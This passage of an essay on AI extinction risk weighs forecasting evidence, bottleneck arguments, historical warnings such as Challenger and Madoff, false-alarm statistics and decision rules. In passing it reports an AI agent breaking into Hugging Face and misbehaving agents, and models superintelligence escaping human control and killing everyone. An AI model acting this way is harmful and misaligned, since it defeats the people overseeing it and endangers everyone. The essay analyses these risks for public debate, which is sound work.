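Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI's solution concerned the equations of fluid flow and that a computer checked the proof. Todd also cites an estimate from the AI Futures blog that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and he ranks that scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

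Being right about rapid AI progress is only weak evidence that someone is also right about catastrophe, because we would expect rapid progress before either a catastrophe or a long period of prosperity. Suppose progress this fast had a 90% chance of happening if AI is going to cause extinction within ten years, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which would raise an estimated 1% chance of extinction to about 1.8%, and a 10% chance to about 17%.

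Forecasting catastrophe also requires different knowledge. Someone can extend a trend in test scores without knowing whether an AI system would want to harm anyone, whether its makers could stop it or how governments would react. Hinton expected AI to become good at reading medical scans and radiologists to lose their jobs. AI became useful in radiology, but the jobs remained, and he has admitted the mistake, as Dmitri Bolt (2026) recounts in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected it to have little effect on overall employment and economic growth by now.

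The results do weaken some reassuring arguments. Anyone who thought in 2022 that extinction was very unlikely because superintelligence was a century away should reconsider. The superforecasters may have settled on 0.4% partly because they expected slow progress, and to that extent the figure is out of date. If they settled on it because they thought killing everyone would be difficult, Todd's results hardly affect it. Marcus's mistake about mathematics is a reason to trust him less on what AI can do, but it has little bearing on his argument that societies are resilient.

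### The case for bottlenecks

The most developed case against imminent catastrophe accepts that AI is improving quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out the basis for this case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being separate species with their own plans. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) updates the argument.

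Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast AI progresses. A new drug, for example, has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation, however quickly a computer designed it. That makes it harder for superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases within a few years, as some enthusiasts expect. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and would like researchers to find out which parts of drug testing could safely go faster.

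Kapoor and colleagues see the same mistake in AI companies and many of their fiercest critics. Both imagine a superintelligence so powerful that it overcomes every obstacle, and they disagree mainly about whether it will then cure us or kill us. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who want to preserve every institution as it is, because they think institutions will need serious reform to cope with AI.

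Their second main argument concerns recursive self-improvement, which they take seriously enough to test. Most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. If AI can't decide which questions are worth asking or recognise a worthwhile result, it may speed up human researchers for years without replacing them.

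Neither METR's estimate nor the progress in mathematics refutes this claim, since METR measured well-specified tasks and a computer can check a proof. But the results in mathematics are at least some evidence against it. Todd had also expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, and says this was one reason his forecasts were too low. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, so their claim could fail too. If reviewers begin accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will lose an important part of their case.

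Finally, they argue that making AI systems safe should be only one of several defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society also needs resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better-protected computer systems, for example, would help whether the attacker was a criminal using AI or an AI acting alone.

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly works better for benefits than for attacks. Before a new AI system can help patients, a hospital has to adopt it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agent for the agent to break in. But an AI trying to kill everyone would still need laboratories, factories and electricity, and people control most of those.

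The effect on an estimate of extinction risk can be large. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, a 40% chance of escaping human control if it arrives, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it escapes. Their estimate of extinction risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Kapoor and colleagues might convince this person that physical and social obstacles would reduce the last figure to 10%, without disputing METR's measurements or the misbehaving agents. The estimate would then fall to 2%, but the chance of losing control of a superintelligence would still be 20%.

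## Dismissed warnings, false alarms and the cost of each error

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2% still has to decide what to do about it. People who want governments to act on AI often point out that authorities have ignored correct warnings before, and their opponents list alarms that proved false. Examples of both are easy to find, but it is harder to work out how many false alarms there are for each correct warning, and how the harm from a needless precaution compares with the harm from a missed disaster.

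### The seals on the space shuttle

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. After the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, he inspected the used boosters and found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the seals. That July he wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that if a joint failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reprints his memo.

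Thiokol responded by setting up a team to work on the seals. But Boisjoly's boss had stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators in February 1986, according to his account at the Online Ethics Center.

On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls pressing Thiokol's engineering managers hard that day to oppose any launch below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol gave NASA that advice in writing. NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, since gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

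NASA's objection sounded reasonable because the discussion centred on flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. The pattern is much clearer when flights without seal damage are included. Seals were damaged on all four launches with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent trouble with the seals, Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they very probably would not have launched if they had known everything. Boisjoly's warning never reached the most senior officials, so they did not consider it and reject it.

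The managers who did hear the warning reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly later testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. At a televised hearing after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, dipped O-ring rubber in iced water and showed that it sprang back slowly. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him for speaking out, and he left the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

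### Madoff's impossible returns

Harry Markopolos had a stronger case than Boisjoly and eight years to make it. He worked for a Boston investment firm that competed with Bernard Madoff, one of the most powerful men on Wall Street. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with money from new ones. Markopolos told Congress that he became suspicious within five minutes of reading about Madoff's strategy and needed about four hours of modelling to prove it could not work (House Financial Services Committee, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009).

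Madoff's reported profits rose in an almost straight line, whatever the stock market did. A congressman objected that this could be luck. But Madoff also claimed to protect his investments with stock-index options, and his strategy would have needed several times as many options as existed, a number anyone could look up in *The Wall Street Journal*.

Markopolos first took this evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in May 2000, when he estimated the fraud at $3 billion to $7 billion. He returned repeatedly with more evidence. In 2005 he gave the SEC about 30 warning signs and estimated the fraud at $30 billion.

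The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, later explained that enforcement staff had discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider at Madoff's firm and because he had mentioned a reward, which made them think he was after money (the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010)). The reward was a poor reason to doubt him. Markopolos had offered two explanations for Madoff's returns: a Ponzi scheme, which he called highly likely, and trading ahead of customers' orders, which he thought unlikely. Only the second could have earned him a reward.

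He also had some of the outward signs of a crank. He kept sending long, unsigned reports, had a low opinion of the experts he was writing to, and feared that Madoff might have him killed. Madoff, by contrast, seemed respectable. According to Cooley's *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled*, he did not fit the staff's "profile" of someone who would run a Ponzi scheme. He told junior examiners that he was on the shortlist to run the SEC. In 2006, investigators asked him about his returns and accepted his explanation that he had a "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

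The SEC could have settled the matter without deciding which man to trust. Kotz said that a single phone call or letter to one of the independent bodies that record trades would have exposed the fraud. Examiners drafted such a letter but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to read. Madoff was hardly trading, so the reply would have been very short. Gustl Mollath's accusations against his wife's bank were dismissed in a similar way, though records held by someone else could have settled them.

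Markopolos never persuaded the SEC. The financial crisis of 2008 left Madoff without enough money to repay investors, and he confessed that December. Prosecutors estimated the losses at $13 billion to $65 billion.

### A hole in the ozone layer

In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They had worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed this. Lemonick, writing for Climate Central, says that the work was theoretical and that even some colleagues scorned it.

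Manufacturers were much harsher. History of Information quotes the chairman of DuPont, a major producer of CFCs, as calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". The inventor of the modern spray-can valve complained about Rowland to the head of Rowland's university, UC Irvine. According to the university, an industry magazine suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of aerosols.

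DuPont also made a more respectable argument. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a 1975 advertisement in which the company asked for more facts before anyone "hypothesized out of existence" a valuable industry. More facts were desirable, but CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so waiting for visible damage meant accepting much more of it.

Although the National Academy of Sciences recommended going slowly when it supported the theory in 1976, US federal agencies were already planning warning labels and bans by the end of that year, as Resources for the Future's *Aerosol Sprays* reported at the time. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Japan and most European countries were more cautious.

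In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% in spring. Rowland and Molina had been right about the danger, but they had predicted a far smaller loss because their calculations did not include the reactions on icy clouds that cause most of the Antarctic depletion. In 1987, 46 nations agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. OpenMind notes that DuPont's president was still telling the Senate in 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Within a month, after a major review of the measurements, the company announced that it would phase out CFC production.

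In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Rowland and Molina shared the 1995 Nobel prize in chemistry.

### Famine and swine flu

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich was at least as confident as Rowland. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He had reasons for concern, since the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before, and India had just relied on American grain to get through two severe droughts.

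Famines in the 1970s killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. Plant breeders had developed wheat and rice that yielded far more grain, and food production grew faster than population. Ehrlich maintained that he had been right about the basic problem and wrong mainly about timing, since modern farming uses up soil, water and fuel. Whether humanity can feed itself in the long run is still debatable, but his forecast for the 1970s gave a date and a number, so we can tell that it was wrong.

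Acting on that forecast could have been disastrous. Ehrlich endorsed a proposal to end food aid to countries supposedly beyond saving, including India. Within a few years India was growing much more wheat, but many people would have died in the meantime if donors had followed the proposal.

The 1976 swine flu alarm came from inside the government. Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how 12 soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey that January, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. Every new flu strain scientists had seen had been followed by a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

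The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before reports emerged of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. By mid-December officials had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease appeared to be at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated. The government suspended the programme, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

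In this case the outliers were less worried than the majority. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms, and concluded, correctly, that mass vaccination was unnecessary. An expert majority can worry too much or too little, so past cases of authorities ignoring outliers are no reason to believe the more frightening side.

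### The warnings nobody remembers

Boisjoly, Markopolos and Rowland are famous because events proved them right. Judging warnings by such examples is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed some selection.

Suppose people issue 1,000 outlier warnings, meaning warnings of serious harm that most relevant experts or authorities reject, and 20 of them are true. Historians later write about ten of the true ones and ten of the most colourful false ones. Someone who reads all 20 accounts will think that half of outlier warnings are true, when the real figure is 2%.

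Good examples of failed outlier warnings are hard to find, because nobody writes books about an engineer who warned his managers about a part that never broke. Ehrlich was not an outlier, since many experts in the 1960s shared his view, and the swine flu alarm was official policy.

The bias can also work the other way, because a warning that people act on may look false afterwards. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, there might have been no Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont could have claimed that Rowland had frightened everyone over nothing. Even after the hole had been observed, a 1994 book listed ozone depletion among its environmental false alarms.

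In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, studied Markopolos and others who had correctly predicted disasters, to work out how to recognise a correct warning in time. They called these people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, and looked for common features in the warning, the person giving it, the critics and the officials who had to decide. Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who reasons from data, feels personally responsible and often annoys people. One common reason for rejecting a Cassandra's warning is that the disaster has never happened before.

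Clarke and Eddy then applied these features to seven open cases, including pandemics, sea-level rise, asteroids and AI, with Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra for AI. Three years later a pandemic did occur, though a coronavirus caused it, not the flu that experts had most feared. This counts only slightly in the book's favour, because pandemics occur every few decades.

The main weakness of their method is that it starts with people who turned out to be right. Suppose 80% of correct outliers are data-driven experts who annoy people. If 20% of mistaken outliers also fit that description, it has a likelihood ratio of 4 and is quite useful, but if 80% of them do, the ratio is 1 and the description is useless. Only a study of failed warnings could show which is closer to the truth.

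### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected cases that somebody had called a false alarm and checked whether the label was fair. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a few books and reports.

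They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the supposed risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The cases on their list break down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
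| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms concerned irradiated food, a sweetener (saccharin) that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and a maize disease that American officials wrongly expected to devastate a second harvest. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers and that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

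Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) based the original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, on the same 88 cases. In his response, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of counting but criticized how the study did it. He argued that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, a risk might count as real because a company had contaminated its own product, or because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, even if no one had shown any harm. Such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but doubt that this would change the overall result.

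The rule about regulators matters just as much. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and led British parents to leave children unvaccinated, but it doesn't count as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine. If all 11 alarms on which regulators never acted were false, false alarms would make up 15 of the 43 cases in which the alarm was either real or false. That is about 35%, far above four in 88. The 35% is probably too high, since at least one of the 11 alarms, over a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, turned out to be well founded.

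The review also can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are false, because its cases are warnings that critics had already singled out as false, not a random sample. Many of them came from mainstream scientists rather than outliers. The review does give a rough measure of how far to trust someone who calls a warning a false alarm. By Hansen and Tickner's criteria, that is not very far. Critics had also called global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer false alarms.

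### Screening 1,000 warnings

Nobody knows what share of outlier warnings are true, so the 2% in the earlier example is only a guess, but it is still useful for estimating what a good filter could achieve. Suppose an agency receives those 1,000 warnings and has a test that catches 80% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones.

| | True warnings | False warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
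| Passed | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Rejected | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The filter does well by most standards. It cuts the number of warnings by almost nine-tenths and raises the share that are true from 2% to 14%. But six out of seven warnings that pass are still false, so passing justifies investigating a warning but not yet believing it. The agency has also rejected four true warnings and has no way of knowing which they are. Its staff will feel that their judgement is excellent, because they are right about more than 99% of the warnings they reject.

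A stricter filter would reduce false alarms but dismiss more true warnings. If the agency put the 114 warnings through a second test that was just as accurate and independent of the first, about 23 would pass, and more than half of those, about 13, would be true. But across the two tests, the agency would have dismissed about seven of the original 20 true warnings.

Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how much an investigation costs. If a proper investigation costs $100,000 and always finds the truth, investigating the 114 costs $11.4 million. Investigating the other 886 would cost another $88.6 million and find four more true warnings, at about $22 million each. An agency that deals with faulty toasters should keep the filter, but one that might be missing another Madoff should consider investigating every warning. However, a congressman at Markopolos's hearing noted that the SEC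 reports receiving tens of thousands of complaints.

The SEC's actual filter was worse than the hypothetical one. The SEC considered whether the accuser was an insider or hoped for a reward, which is weak evidence of whether an accusation is true. If it had checked whether the options Madoff claimed to trade existed, it would have rejected most mistaken accusations and kept the correct one.

### When to act

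A common rule for deciding whether to take a precaution is to act when:

probability × harm × share of the harm prevented > cost

Boisjoly's case shows how little certainty this can require. Suppose that waiting for warmer weather would have cost $5 million and removed the extra danger from the cold, and that losing the shuttle would cost $2 billion, not counting the lives of the crew. Waiting was then worthwhile if the cold raised the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 400 ($5 million divided by $2 billion). Under this rule, the engineers did not have to prove that the seals would fail, which they could not do.

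The probability needed also varies enormously with the action. Suppose someone warns that a food additive will do $10 billion of harm. Banning it at once would cost $2 billion and prevent $8 billion of that harm. An inquiry would cost $1 million and prevent nothing by itself, but if it found that the danger was real, the government could then ban the additive, for a net saving of about $6 billion.

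| Action | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry, then a ban if needed | $1 million | 60%, after paying for the ban | 1 in 6,000 |
| Immediate ban | $2 billion | 80% | 1 in 4 |

A warning that has passed the agency's filter has a 14% chance of being true, which is far more than enough to justify the inquiry but not the ban. So an official can reasonably think a warning is probably false and still order an inquiry. The case for the inquiry is weaker if most of the harm will have happened by the time it ends, or if nobody will act on the result.

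The swine flu programme looks more reasonable by this rule than by its outcome. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If a new one would cost the same and vaccination would prevent half the loss, spending $135 million made sense at any probability above about 7%. With lawsuits and state spending, the real cost was probably nearer $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 12%. The White House budget office did ask how likely an epidemic was. Storing the vaccine instead of giving it right away would have saved little on production but avoided most of the injuries and lawsuits. The risk was that people would be vaccinated too late.

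For AI catastrophe it is simpler to count lives. Suppose a worldwide ban on superintelligence would cause 10 million deaths by delaying new medicines, and would prevent a quarter of the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the ban is worthwhile if the probability of extinction exceeds 10 million/(8 billion × 0.25), or 0.5%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.4% should narrowly oppose it, and someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% should support it. But if the ban would prevent only 1% of the risk, because some countries would ignore it, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and both should oppose it. People can therefore agree about the danger and disagree about the ban, or the reverse.

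These numbers matter much less when the action is inexpensive. Outside investigations of every serious incident with an AI agent would cost very little by comparison, and the superforecasters, Hubinger and LeCun could all support them.

### What false alarms cost

The economist Talbot Page argued in the 1970s that regulators should worry more about missing a toxic chemical than about restricting a harmless one, because a missed hazard usually does far more harm than an unnecessary restriction. The National Academies point out that his argument depends on some generous assumptions, including that money spent on one hazard isn't needed for another and that removing a hazard creates no serious new ones.

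Nitrites in bacon show why the last assumption matters. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form chemicals that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators rejected a ban, lowered the permitted amount and required manufacturers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. A ban on AI research could similarly create new risks, for example by moving the work to secret laboratories.

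False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings. If a town evacuates nine times for floods that never arrive, and half of its people stay at home the tenth time, the tenth warning will prevent only about half as much harm as it could have. Warnings can also damage health even when no authority acts on them. The invented student who lost sleep and stopped going to lectures is harmed by the AI warnings whether or not they are true.

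Decision-makers may still be too reluctant to act. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the burdens of prevention are usually immediate and fall on identifiable people, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is harder to attribute. A NASA manager who delays a launch has to explain the delay right away, but if the launch goes ahead and nothing goes wrong, people rarely ask how close it came to failing.

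### Pascal's mugging

The rule also fails when someone claims the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger says he will use magical powers to kill a trillion trillion people in another universe unless you give him $10. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion. A trillion trillion divided by a quadrillion is a billion, so by the rule you should pay to save an expected billion lives. If you think the chance is even smaller, he can threaten to kill more people.

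Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, but philosophers disagree about why. One answer is that the probability you assign to the threat should fall at least as fast as its size grows, because the mugger can add zeros without any effort. Another is to limit how much any outcome can count. A third is to ignore very small probabilities, though this requires an arbitrary cut-off, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Paying may also be just as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, since another stranger might be planning to punish people who give in to muggers.

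If the probability of AI catastrophe is anywhere near the figures that AI researchers give, worrying about it is different from falling for Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome dictates a decision. Some critics think the two are the same mistake, but people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 5%, or even 0.4%, and nobody calls that Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky himself rejects the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction would be reason enough to pay attention to AI.

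The objection is stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If humanity could have 10 quadrillion descendants, a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 trillion saves an expected 1,000 lives, which would make it better than almost any other use of the money. But nobody can measure a change of one in 10 trillion, and a donor who can't tell whether the money will raise or lower the risk has no reason to expect it to save anyone.
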